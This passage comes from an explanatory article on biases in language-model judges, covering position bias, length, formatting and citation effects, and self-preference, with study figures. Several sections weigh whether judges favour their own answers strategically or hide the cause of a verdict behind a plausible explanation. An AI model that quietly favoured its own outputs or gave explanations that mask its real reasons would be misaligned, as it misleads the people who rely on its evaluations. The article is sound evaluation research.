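| Judge | Chose the first slot in both orders | Chose the second slot in both orders | Mixed | Second slot's share of consistent slot choices |
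|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 64.2% |

The shares in the last column cover only the pairs on which a judge chose the same slot in both orders, and so a different summary each time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that is 794 of 795 pairs. The shares exclude ties, pairs on which the judge chose the same summary both times, and mixed cases, in which the judge presumably declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

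A high share doesn't mean that a judge is often biased. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose by slot on about 10% of pairs, GPT-4o-mini on about 30% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on nearly 80%. Zhang and colleagues estimate their position biases at −0.11, −0.57 and −2.35, respectively. Doubling these estimates gives log-odds, which imply that the first of two equally good summaries would win about 45%, 24% and 1% of the time when the judge picks a winner.

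These estimates are rough. When Zhang and colleagues tested their method on an artificial judge with a bias of 2.0, it returned 1.40. They also could not rule out a bias of zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although a fair coin would produce a split as uneven as 38 to 68 only about once in 200 tries. A more serious problem is that the first summary was always labelled "Assistant A" and the second "Assistant B", so swapping the summaries cannot distinguish a preference for the second slot from a preference for the letter B. Claude-v1's behaviour in 2023 shows that judges can have label preferences.

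### Why order affects the verdict

Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came either from the training data or from the way language models process text, but they did not determine which. A language model processes text from left to right, using attention to draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. It can therefore use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. The model also has to encode each token's position, and many encodings can make nearby tokens count for more than distant ones, so the second answer may count for more because it is closer to the verdict.

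These features treat the two answers differently, but they don't determine which one benefits. The first answer could benefit because every later token can draw on it, and the second because it is closer to the verdict. Claude-v1 favoured the first slot under the default prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly neutral. So the architecture probably makes an order effect possible, and training determines its size and direction. A model trained mostly on drafts followed by improved versions, for example, might learn to predict that the better text comes second. Prompts and tasks also differed between the 2023 and 2026 studies, which may explain some of the reversal.

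The log-odds model shows why order matters most when two answers are close in quality. With the order effect of 0.63 from the worked example, moving A from second place to first raises its chance of winning from 35% to 65% if the answers are equally good, but only from 91% to 97% if A is better by 3 units of log-odds. The bias is the same in both cases, but it changes fewer verdicts when the answers differ greatly in quality. Ye and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their finding that biases had more influence on everyday requests than on factual questions, for which one answer was more clearly better. The 2023 test used near-identical answers, so it shows the effect of position bias at close to its largest.

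A judge whose choice depends on position may still assign probabilities that reflect which answer is better. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares two ways of combining the verdicts from both orders. The first takes the judge's chosen letter in each order and calls the result a tie if the two conflict. The second averages the probabilities, as Wataoka and colleagues do, and then chooses a winner. If a judge gives the first slot 0.90 when it holds A and 0.60 when it holds B, the letters conflict, but A's average probability is (0.90 + 0.40)/2, or 0.65, so A wins. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, averaging first raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 56.7% to 73.1%. All of that gain came from pairs on which the two orders gave different results, so the judge was responding to quality even where position changed its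 choice.

Wang and colleagues found that severe position bias became more common when judges wrote out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning also made the judges' probabilities more extreme. But it helped the smaller judges choose the better of two answers more often, so a judge can become more accurate overall even as it becomes more prone to severe position bias.

### What position bias is evidence of

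Error explains position bias best of the three readings. A learned standard can't explain it, because moving a text to another slot doesn't change its quality. The goal reading also fits poorly, because favouring a slot brings about no obvious outcome. If the order is random, a judge that always picks the second slot gives each answer half of the wins on average. Under MacDermott and colleagues' proposed measure, this judge would score zero for pursuing either answer's success.

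Zhang and colleagues' prompt let the judge declare a tie, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 still named two different winners on 794 pairs. The judge therefore wasn't simply making a forced guess between equal answers.

One can invent a goal that would produce the same verdicts. Suppose a judge wanted newer models to win and had learned that developers usually put the newer model's answer second. It would favour the second slot, and the swap test wouldn't expose the goal, because a blind judge doesn't know that anyone has swapped the answers. But if a researcher told this judge which answer came from the newer model, it should favour that answer in either slot. Until someone observes this, the supposed goal explains nothing that a fixed bias towards the second slot doesn't already explain.

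### Adding length without adding content

Testing whether a judge favors length itself requires lengthening an answer without improving it, because the longer of two different answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword every item without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so that each point appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. All three judges correctly declared a tie when given two identical answers.

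GPT-4's result is more impressive than it looks because GPT-4 wrote the padding, so any preference for its own writing would have pushed it towards the padded version.

The other two judges may have favored the padded list for its length, or they may have failed to notice the repetition. A standard of thoroughness should give no credit for making a point twice, but a judge that took the list for ten separate points would be applying a sensible standard to a text it had misread. A researcher could check by asking the judge how many different points the list makes. If it answered "five" and still preferred the padded list, length alone would be the better explanation.

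Ye and colleagues ran a larger test called CALM. For 500 factual and mathematical questions, they had GPT-4-Turbo write a good answer and a weaker one. They then told GPT-4o to lengthen an answer without going beyond what the original covered. In another version, GPT-4o changed the emotional tone. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed after each edit, and the share that changed when the judge saw the same pair again.

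| Judge | Same pair again | Longer answer | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1.0% | 8.5% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 2.3% | 30.1% |
| GLM-4 | 3.0% | 11.3% | 32.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.6% | 11.6% | 34.9% |

Extra length changed a modest share of verdicts, but far more than noise did, and emotional tone changed many more. The two edits can overlap. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the lengthened solution to a vector problem also became chatty, with asides such as "ya know?", so a judge that changed its verdict might have been reacting to the slang.

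The figures also don't show which way the verdicts moved. Ye and colleagues report that as answers grew longer without getting better, some judges became more likely to prefer them and others less likely. A judge that marks down wordy answers may be applying a standard of concision, or it may be overcorrecting and would also penalise an answer that needed to be long. A researcher could test which by adding useful detail to a short answer and seeing whether its marks went up.

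### Length-controlled win rates

Benchmark developers can't rewrite every answer, so they often correct for length with statistics. AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, has a length-controlled win rate that Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. The method fits a regression to the judge's verdicts and then uses it to predict how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In its simplest form, the regression is

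$$\ln\frac{P(\text{win})}{P(\text{loss})} = m + c\,d$$

where $d$ is the difference in length, $c$ is the judge's response to length and $m$ is what remains when the lengths are equal. Suppose a model wins 70% of the time when its answer is one unit longer than the baseline's, and 40% of the time when it is one unit shorter. The arithmetic is the same as in the swap test. It gives 0.22 for $m$ and 0.63 for $c$, so the length-controlled win rate is about 55%. If four-fifths of the model's answers were longer, its ordinary win rate would be 64%, and the correction would remove about nine points.

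Unlike the swap test, which puts each answer in both slots, the regression compares different answers, and the longer ones may have won because they were better. In that case, $c$ partly reflects quality, and the correction removes wins the model deserved. The figure shows how verdicts correlate with length, but it can't show whether the judge has a length bias.

Zhang and colleagues suggest extending their order-swap model to length and formatting, but leave the testing to future work. Swapping the order of two answers can't by itself separate a judge's preference for length from differences in quality, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap. Separating them requires an edited answer or independent quality labels.

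### Formatting

The same kind of edit works for formatting. A researcher writes one answer twice, once in plain paragraphs and once with headings and a list, and has the judge compare each version with the same rival answer. The researcher should ideally repeat this for several kinds of request, because a list of steps makes a recipe easier to follow but doesn't help a letter of condolence. A judge with a sensible standard of presentation should reward the list in the recipe and mark it down in the letter, whereas a judge with a simple formatting error would reward it in both.

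Invented citations are a related case because they make an answer look scholarly without supporting it. When Ye and colleagues added such citations, ChatGPT changed its verdict on 33.8% of pairs and Claude 3.5 on 13.5%. When the models judged similar pairs again with nothing added, they changed 9.4% and 8.5% of their verdicts, respectively. Invented web addresses changed fewer verdicts than invented quotations or book references.

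Judges gave the citations as a reason for their choice. That fits a learned standard better than a reaction to surface features alone, since good answers often do cite sources and many readers value this. The judges' mistake was treating references as support without checking them. Developers could use software to check that each source exists, which should help whether or not the judges' standard changes.

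### Comparison with human raters

Human judgement also shows order effects, as Zheng and colleagues point out. If a tired teacher gives higher marks to the papers at the top of the pile, nobody takes that as a sign of a goal, and position bias in a language-model judge is no better evidence of one.

Length and formatting biases may also come from human preferences. Developers often train chat models on people's choices between answers. If people choose longer or tidier answers because these are usually better, a model may learn to value length and tidiness in themselves. Ye and colleagues make a similar suggestion about emotional tone, that models may have picked up a human tendency to let feelings affect judgement. A bias learned this way would be a standard, even if it sometimes led the judge to the wrong verdict.

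However, human raters don't all share one standard. Zhang and colleagues used summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had scored. They predicted each rater's preferences from GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in both orders, and were right 59.5% of the time for experts and 39.2% for crowdworkers. When they used the other human raters' preferences instead, they were right 43.7% of the time for experts and 68.9% for crowdworkers. A researcher who used the crowdworkers' preferences as the reference label would therefore find many more errors in this judge than one who used the experts', and the same could happen in tests of length bias.

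These human scores can't show whether people or judges have the stronger position bias. The raters scored each summary on its own, from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues worked out the preferences from those scores, so no rater had a first or second position to favour. A fair comparison would show people and judges the same pairs, in both orders.

### Instructions and explanations

Telling a judge to ignore order doesn't reliably work. Zheng and colleagues' default prompt already told judges to disregard the order of the answers, yet Claude-v1 still favoured the first slot on 75.0% of questions. Adding three sample judgements to the prompt did help, raising the share of cases in which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders from 65.0% to 77.5%. But they warn that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

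Judges can recognise length bias when asked to look for it. Ye and colleagues had two judges inspect judging prompts for signs of bias, and GPT-4-Turbo found length bias in 90% of cases and Claude 3.5 in all of them. Yet extra length had changed 8.5% of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts and 4.8% of Claude 3.5's. The judges evidently had the information that length can mislead a judge, but didn't always use it when judging. Telling a judge to check for padding might therefore work better than telling it to be impartial, because padding is something specific to look for.

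A judge's explanation often gives no hint of the bias. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, an open chat model. When the GPT-3.5 answer came first, GPT-4 called it more detailed and preferred it. When Vicuna's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred that one. A judge might write such an explanation to hide the cause of its verdict, but a judge that had no access to the cause would also have to find its reasons in the texts.

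A researcher could also show the judge both of its verdicts and ask which one it stands by. If position bias is an error, the judge should not defend either verdict strongly, and might well choose by position again. A judge that prefers longer answers because it values thoroughness should be more willing to defend its choice, and should be able to point to the detail that justified it. But whether the judge defends its choice would be weak evidence of whether it has a goal, because models that try to be helpful often give way when a user questions them, and a judge with a goal might do the same. Its verdicts on new pairs after the conversation would be better evidence, because they would show whether the conversation had changed anything besides its explanation.

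## Measuring self-preference apart from answer quality

Zheng and colleagues named self-enhancement bias in 2023 but could not tell from their data whether it existed. Some judges rated their own answers more highly than human voters did. But the differences were small, and the same judges also overrated some other models' answers.

How often a judge picks its own answers doesn't show whether it is biased. A judge that picks its own answer in 90% of pairs overrates its answers if they are better in only 60% of those pairs, but underrates them if they are better in 95%. So researchers need an independent way to tell which answer is better. They have tried human votes, answer keys and other models' votes, but an unbiased judge can still look biased with any of these.

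### Human votes as the reference

Wataoka and colleagues compared eight judges with people who had voted on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. For each judge, they took the pairs that included one of its own answers and measured how often it agreed with the voters:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{voter picks own}) - P(\text{judge picks rival} \mid \text{voter picks rival})$$

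A judge that agrees with voters equally often in both cases scores 0. The idea comes from work on fair classifiers, in which researchers check, for example, whether a lending program identifies reliable borrowers equally well in every group.

GPT-4's verdicts were as follows.

| Voters preferred | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer (1,960 pairs) | 1,852 | 108 |
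| The rival's answer (278 pairs) | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with voters on 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs in which they preferred its answer (0.945), and on 118 of the 278 in which they preferred the rival's (0.425). The difference between these rates, 0.52, was its bias score, the highest of the eight models. Two open models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, had the next highest scores. Three others scored below zero, meaning that they were biased against their own answers.

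But a judge with no self-preference can also score above zero. Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and the judge picks the worse answer 20% of the time, whoever wrote it. If voters never made mistakes, the judge would agree with them 80% of the time whether they preferred its answer or the rival's, and it would score 0. Suppose instead that voters also pick the worse answer 20% of the time, independently of the judge. They will prefer the judge's answer in 680 pairs and be right about 640 of them. They will prefer the rival's answer in 320 pairs and be right about only 160. The judge will agree with them on 520 of the 680 (76%) and 160 of the 320 (50%), so its score will be 0.26. It appears to favor its own answers because they were in fact better in half of the pairs where voters preferred the rival's.

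GPT-4's score is especially vulnerable to this problem because voters preferred its answers in 88% of pairs. The four counts in the table are exactly what we would expect from an unbiased judge if GPT-4's answers were really better in 94.4% of pairs, GPT-4 misjudged 5.1% of pairs and voters misjudged 7.7%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was unbiased, since a model with three adjustable numbers can fit many such tables. But an error rate of about 8% among voters is plausible, because people comparing MT-Bench answers disagreed with each other far more often than that.

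Some disagreements between judges and voters may also come from differences in taste. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of "the blue items". GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, then listed some common blue objects, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. Voters preferred GPT-3.5's direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4 may have favoured its own text, or it may favour such caveats in anyone's answer.

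### Tasks with a correct answer

If a program can check the answers, voters' mistakes don't matter. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a test of general knowledge (MMLU) and a set of programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

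Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-preference for cases where exactly one of the two answers is correct. Self-preference is legitimate if the judge picks its own correct answer over a wrong one, and harmful if it picks its own wrong answer over a correct one.

A judge's preference for its own answers can be mostly deserved even if the judge is very biased when its answer is wrong. Suppose exactly one answer is correct in each of 100 pairs, and the judge's own answer is correct in 95 of them. It picks itself in 94 of those 95 pairs and in 4 of the other 5. Then 96% of its 98 votes for itself are deserved, but it also picked itself in 80% of the pairs where its answer was wrong. The judges' results on MATH-500 show the same pattern.

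| Judge | Picked its own answer, all pairs | Share of those picks that were deserved, where one answer was correct | Picked its own wrong answer over a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 76.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5% | 93.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |

Models that solved more tasks also judged them better, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three datasets. Strong judges therefore favoured their own answers mostly because those answers were right. But when their answers were wrong, the strongest judges tended to pick them more often than weaker judges picked their own, particularly on MATH-500 and MMLU.

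The 86.2% for Qwen2.5-72B is based on few pairs, because the model seldom failed a problem that a rival solved. The figure is an unweighted average of its rates against seven rivals. The rate was 100% against five of them, but 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral Small, both of which beat it more often than the weaker rivals did.

A more basic difficulty is that a judge can pick its own wrong answer without regard for who wrote it. A pupil who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will mark 54 as correct on anybody's paper. Similarly, the misunderstanding that led a model to a wrong solution may make that solution look right when the model judges it. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, the rate at which it picked its own wrong mathematics answers fell from 56.9% to 19.3%, as one would expect if it had overlooked many of its mistakes. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell only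 from 71.0% to 56.2%.

### Votes from other models

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used in place of one the combined vote of three models that had written neither answer (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). The paper measures self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the three models give them. Wei-Lin Chen's group, which ran the tests on checkable tasks, is a separate one.

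The reference vote can change the conclusion about a judge. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so Qwen seemed to favour itself slightly. But the reference models gave them 54.5%, which means Qwen had underrated its own answers by 2.2 points.

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found that larger judges had scores closer to zero. When Qwen2.5 models compared their own answers with Llama-3.1-70B's, the 0.5B-parameter model scored 41.7 points and the 14B model scored 2.1. But a judge that tossed a coin would pick its own answers 50% of the time, so it would also score 41.7 if the reference models preferred its answers only 8.3% of the time. If they usually preferred its answers, the same judge would seem biased against itself. A small model's high score may therefore mean only that it writes poor answers and can't tell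 that they are poor.

The same doubt applies to the group's finding that Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 points before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and 0.2 points after it. If the first score reflected real self-preference, the model must have acquired it from learning to predict text, before any training to be helpful or please a user. But the score could also reflect how badly a model follows a judging prompt before post-training.

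Like position bias, self-preference changes fewer verdicts when the answers differ greatly in quality, so the same bias produces a lower score. A judge that adds 0.85 to the log-odds of its own answer scores 20 points if the answers are equally good, but under 3 points if its own is already better by 3 log-odds units. For example, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 0.6 points against Llama-3.1-70B, but the reference models had given QwQ-32B's answers a win rate of 92.4%, so its score could not have exceeded 7.6 points.

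As a check, people compared two Llama models' answers to 100 requests. They preferred the larger model's answer on 63% of requests, close to the reference models' 66%. But they picked the same winner as the reference models on only 74 of the 100 requests. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out in a win rate, but they matter when a researcher uses the reference models' labels to decide which of a judge's votes were undeserved.

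In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models each answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the answers anonymised. An answer's score is its average rank from the other seven models minus its rank from the model that wrote it. If the other models place an answer 4.2nd on average and the model that wrote it places it 3rd, the score is 1.2 positions.

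The average score was 1.22, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The effect persisted when the judges had no list of grading criteria. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients.

Random error can't easily explain this result. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answer 4.5th on average, so it would seem to overrate its answers if they usually came near the bottom and underrate them if they usually came near the top. But all eight judges favoured themselves, including those with strong answers.

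A judge's preference for its own answers could still come from a learned standard. Suppose one model treats a list of drug interactions as essential to a good medical answer, and the other seven do not. It will include such lists in its own answers and favour any answer that has one. It will therefore rank its own answers higher than the other models do, even if it would give a rival's identical answer the same rank. Ansari and colleagues held the answer fixed, which removes differences in quality but can't distinguish favouritism from a consistently applied standard.

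### Pairs of equal quality

Another solution is to use only pairs of equally good answers. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models respond to 100 requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers treated two responses as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

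Each of the 20 models then judged its own responses against responses of equal quality from other models. Yang and colleagues counted how often each judge picked its own response in both presentation orders. They subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge picked a designated response in both orders when other models had written both responses.

| Judge | Picked its own in both orders | Baseline | Difference |
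|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own responses by a statistically significant margin, and nine disfavoured them.

The baseline that Yang and colleagues use to remove general preferences for length or style can't do so as they define it. Each pair of responses from other models counts twice, once with each response as the designated one. If the judge picks the same response in both orders, exactly one of the two counts is a success, whichever response it prefers. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge's choice doesn't depend on order. That share is about 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1% for Llama-3.2-3B, whose near-zero score therefore shows only that order determined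 almost all of its choices.

A judge might always prefer plain writing, write plainly itself and give the same verdict whichever response comes first. If its rivals write more ornately, it will pick its own response in nearly every pair. Its baseline will be 50%, and its score will be close to 0.50 even though it ignores authorship.

The pairs labeled equal may also differ in quality. When GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same response, their scores differed by a median of 0.38, more than the 0.25 threshold for calling a pair equal. Averaging the two scores reduces this noise, and when three experts grouped the closest responses by quality, their groups matched the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. But averaging would not remove a bias that GPT-5 and Gemini shared. If both overrated Claude's style, many of Claude's "equal" responses would be worse than the ones they were paired with, and Claude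 would be right to pick the others.

Yang and colleagues call judges that can recognise quality but favour themselves "Machiavellian", and describe their self-preference as strategic. A judge gets this label if it picks the better response in at least 80% of clear-cut pairs and has a self-preference score above 0.08. A judge that strongly prefers its own style would meet both criteria without any strategy. Asking judges to choose the better response separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Part of the bias therefore depends on how the question is asked, which is compatible with either strategy or a preference for the judge's own style.

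### The judge's mistakes against another model's

A judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to grade it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a control that the earlier studies lacked.

Suppose the correct answer to a mathematics problem is 12. The judge answered 15, and a reference model answered 12. If the judge compares the two answers and gives its own a probability of 0.60, it seems to favour itself. The researcher then replaces the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer and runs the comparison again. If the judge gives that answer a probability of 0.55, it is nearly as mistaken about another model's wrong answer, and only 0.05 of the original 0.60 is specific to its own.

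For each question on which the judge's answer was inferior, the measure is

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{judge picks own over reference}) - P(\text{judge picks control over reference})$$

Here "own" is the judge's inferior answer, "control" is an inferior answer from the control model, and "reference" is the better answer from the reference model. Roytburg and colleagues average each probability over both orders of presentation. They also average the second probability over the control models if several of them failed the question. They then average the excess over all such questions and use a paired t-test to check whether it is above zero.

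Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, including those of both Chen groups, and reported 37,448 evaluation pairs in total. The table gives some of their results. The control column shows the difference between the other two columns.

| Judge and dataset | Vote for its own inferior answer | Vote for the control's inferior answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
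| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH-500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

On average, the control matched 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Measured self-preference fell from 54.1% to an excess of 20.0 points for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500, and from 65.4% to an excess of 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU. GPT-4, which had the highest self-preference score in Wataoka and colleagues' study, preferred other models' inferior summaries to its own.

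The 54.1% for Qwen2.5-72B is well below the 86.2% that Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found for the same judge on the same problems. Roytburg and colleagues average the judge's probabilities, while Chen and colleagues count the winners and give each rival equal weight.

The control also supports the suspicion about coin-tossing. Roytburg and colleagues reused Zhi-Yuan Chen's data, in which Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B. The 0.5B model gave its own inferior answers 49.8% of the vote, compared with 50.0% for the control's. As the models grew to 32B, the vote for their own inferior answers fell to 22.3%, but its excess over the control rose from about zero to 11.9 points. Larger judges made fewer mistakes in their own favour, but a larger share of those mistakes was specific to their own answers.

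The 89.6% matches the unweighted average of the reductions for 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding the news summaries, in Roytburg and colleagues' results. In 16 of the 50, the judge preferred the control's inferior answer to its own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Capping these at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. The average also gives the many small judges as much weight as the few large ones. For Qwen2.5-72B, the control matched only 60% to 69% of the vote on the three checkable datasets.

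About half of the combinations still had a statistically significant excess, far more than chance would produce. Roytburg and colleagues accept that self-preference exists but argue that earlier studies attributed it to the wrong models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also concludes that most reported self-preference may come from measurement problems, while the cause of the rest remains disputed.

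Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether reasoning before the verdict reduces the excess. The excess fell in 11 of 15 comparisons, including all five on MMLU, but rose for three of the five judges on MATH-500. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, it was 9.4 points without written reasoning and 18.9 with it. The two sets of results cover different numbers of wrong answers, so this comparison is rough, but reasoning doesn't seem to reduce the excess reliably.

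### Does the control remove too much?

Roytburg and colleagues attribute the part of measured self-preference that their control matches to the judge's uncertainty about hard questions. The control shows that the judge votes similarly for its own inferior answers and for other models' inferior answers, but uncertainty is only one possible reason for this.

A judge might also favor both texts for the same reason, since language models learn from overlapping data and often write alike. Suppose a judge would otherwise choose its own wrong answer and the control's over the reference answer half the time each, but its stylistic preference adds 0.85 to the log-odds for its own and 0.70 for the control's. It will then vote for its own 70% of the time and for the control's 67%. The preference raised the vote for its own answer by 20 points, but the difference from the control is only 3. The control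 would therefore remove from the measurement most of a real preference for text that resembles the judge's own.

Roytburg and colleagues found that leaving out control models from the judge's own family changed the results little, so a preference for related models is probably not hiding much of the judge's self-preference. But models from different developers can also write alike. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measures whether judges favour their own model family when they wrote none of the answers themselves, and whether the predictability of the text explains any such preference.

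As further evidence of uncertainty, Roytburg and colleagues report that a judge's votes have similar entropy whether the inferior answer is its own or the control's. Entropy measures how undecided a vote is, and is highest at 50–50 and zero when the judge is certain. The two entropies had a correlation of 0.85. But entropy doesn't show which answer a vote favors, so a judge that gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.60 and the control's 0.40 has the same entropy in both cases, 0.97 bits, despite a 20-point preference for its own.

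The control can also remove too little, because one wrong answer may contain only a slip in the last line while another is nonsense. If a strong judge's mistakes are more convincing than those of the control models, it will prefer its own for good reason. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only the two control models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over the three checkable datasets, the excess for Llama-3.3-70B was then 2 points (standard error 3), so it may well be zero. For Qwen2.5-72B it was 8 points (standard error 4), down from 13 with all the controls.

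A judge's wrong beliefs may also add to the excess. If a judge believes that the answer to a multiple-choice question is C, it will tend to vote for C, and a control model that chose B won't benefit from that belief. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect. If a strong judge fails only 20 questions and the key is wrong on five of them, a quarter of its "undeserved" votes would be correct.

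Both problems largely disappear when the control model gives the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the explanation differs. With such controls, the excess was 8 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 13 for Llama-3.3-70B, each several times its standard error. This is the best evidence that some judges respond to something in their own text besides its conclusion, though they may have preferred their own explanations because those were better written.

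Self-preference is harder to measure on open-ended tasks because the labels come from other models, which have their own biases. Suppose the three reference models are biased against Gemma's style. They will label some of Gemma's good answers as inferior, and Gemma's votes for those answers will look undeserved. The control models' answers that were labeled inferior are more likely to be worse, so Gemma will vote for them less often, and the difference will appear as excess self-preference. This could have contributed to the 22.9 points for Gemma-2-9B on AlpacaEval, the largest excess on any of the open-ended tasks. The reference models mostly agree with each other, but that doesn't rule out a shared bias.

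Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found some evidence that style affects self-preference scores. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style and excluded DeepSeek-V3 from the reference vote. Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. The rewriting may have removed a stylistic advantage, or it may have hidden which model wrote each answer.

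### Goals and the remaining self-preference

The excess over the control is a better test for a goal than a raw win rate. A judge that had the goal of making its own answers win should treat its own wrong answer differently from another model's equally wrong answer, while a judge that was merely confused by the question should treat both the same way. Most of the self-preference measured in earlier studies is not evidence of such a goal, because the judges treated other models' wrong answers in much the same way as their own.

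The control is less useful for detecting a learned standard. A judge applies its standard of good writing to everyone's text, so even a judge with an eccentric standard could show no excess self-preference. A small excess therefore doesn't rule out that a judge's taste is distorting a leaderboard.

Any remaining excess could come from a goal, but a judge that gave a fixed bonus to its own phrasing would produce the same votes. The results also vary in ways we wouldn't expect from a judge with a general aim of winning. Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU and −3.8 on MATH-500, and nine of the 20 models in Yang and colleagues' study disfavoured their own responses.

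The goal explanation could still hold if Llama-3.3-70B recognises its own answers to general-knowledge questions but not its own mathematics. This is a real possibility, because the judges in these comparisons saw no names, and a judge can't favour its own answer on purpose without identifying it. For the same reason, an excess of zero doesn't rule out a goal. The difference in recognition can be tested. If the same judge identifies its own answers no better on MMLU than on MATH-500, recognition can't explain why it favours itself only on MMLU.

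## Testing whether familiarity explains self-preference

In a blind comparison the judge sees no names, so if it favours its own answers, something in the text must be responsible. According to the familiarity account, judges favour text that is predictable to them (text with low perplexity), whoever wrote it, and they favour their own text only for that reason. According to the identity account, they favour text that they recognise as their own or are told is their own.

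A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for it because it picked tokens it found probable. Another model might write "utilise" where the judge would have written "use", and each such choice raises the perplexity a little. Wataoka and colleagues found that every judge whose probabilities they could read gave its own answers a lower average perplexity than other models' answers. They suggest that a judge might mark unpredictable text down because it may not follow what it is reading. Models are trained to predict text, so high perplexity often means that the model has seen little on the subject.

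The two accounts make different predictions when predictability varies. The judge in the earlier example picks its own answer in 70% of pairs of equal quality, a shift of 0.85 in log-odds. Suppose its own answers usually have a perplexity of 4 and the rival's a perplexity of 8. Familiarity could produce the whole shift if each halving of perplexity adds 0.85 to an answer's log-odds. A fixed bonus for the judge's own text could also produce it, or each could contribute half.

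| Perplexity of own answer | Perplexity of rival's answer | Picks own: familiarity only | Picks own: fixed bonus only | Picks own: half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 8 | 4 | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Most real pairs resemble the top row, where the explanations agree. A researcher has to find or make pairs like the other two.

### Comparing answers of equal perplexity

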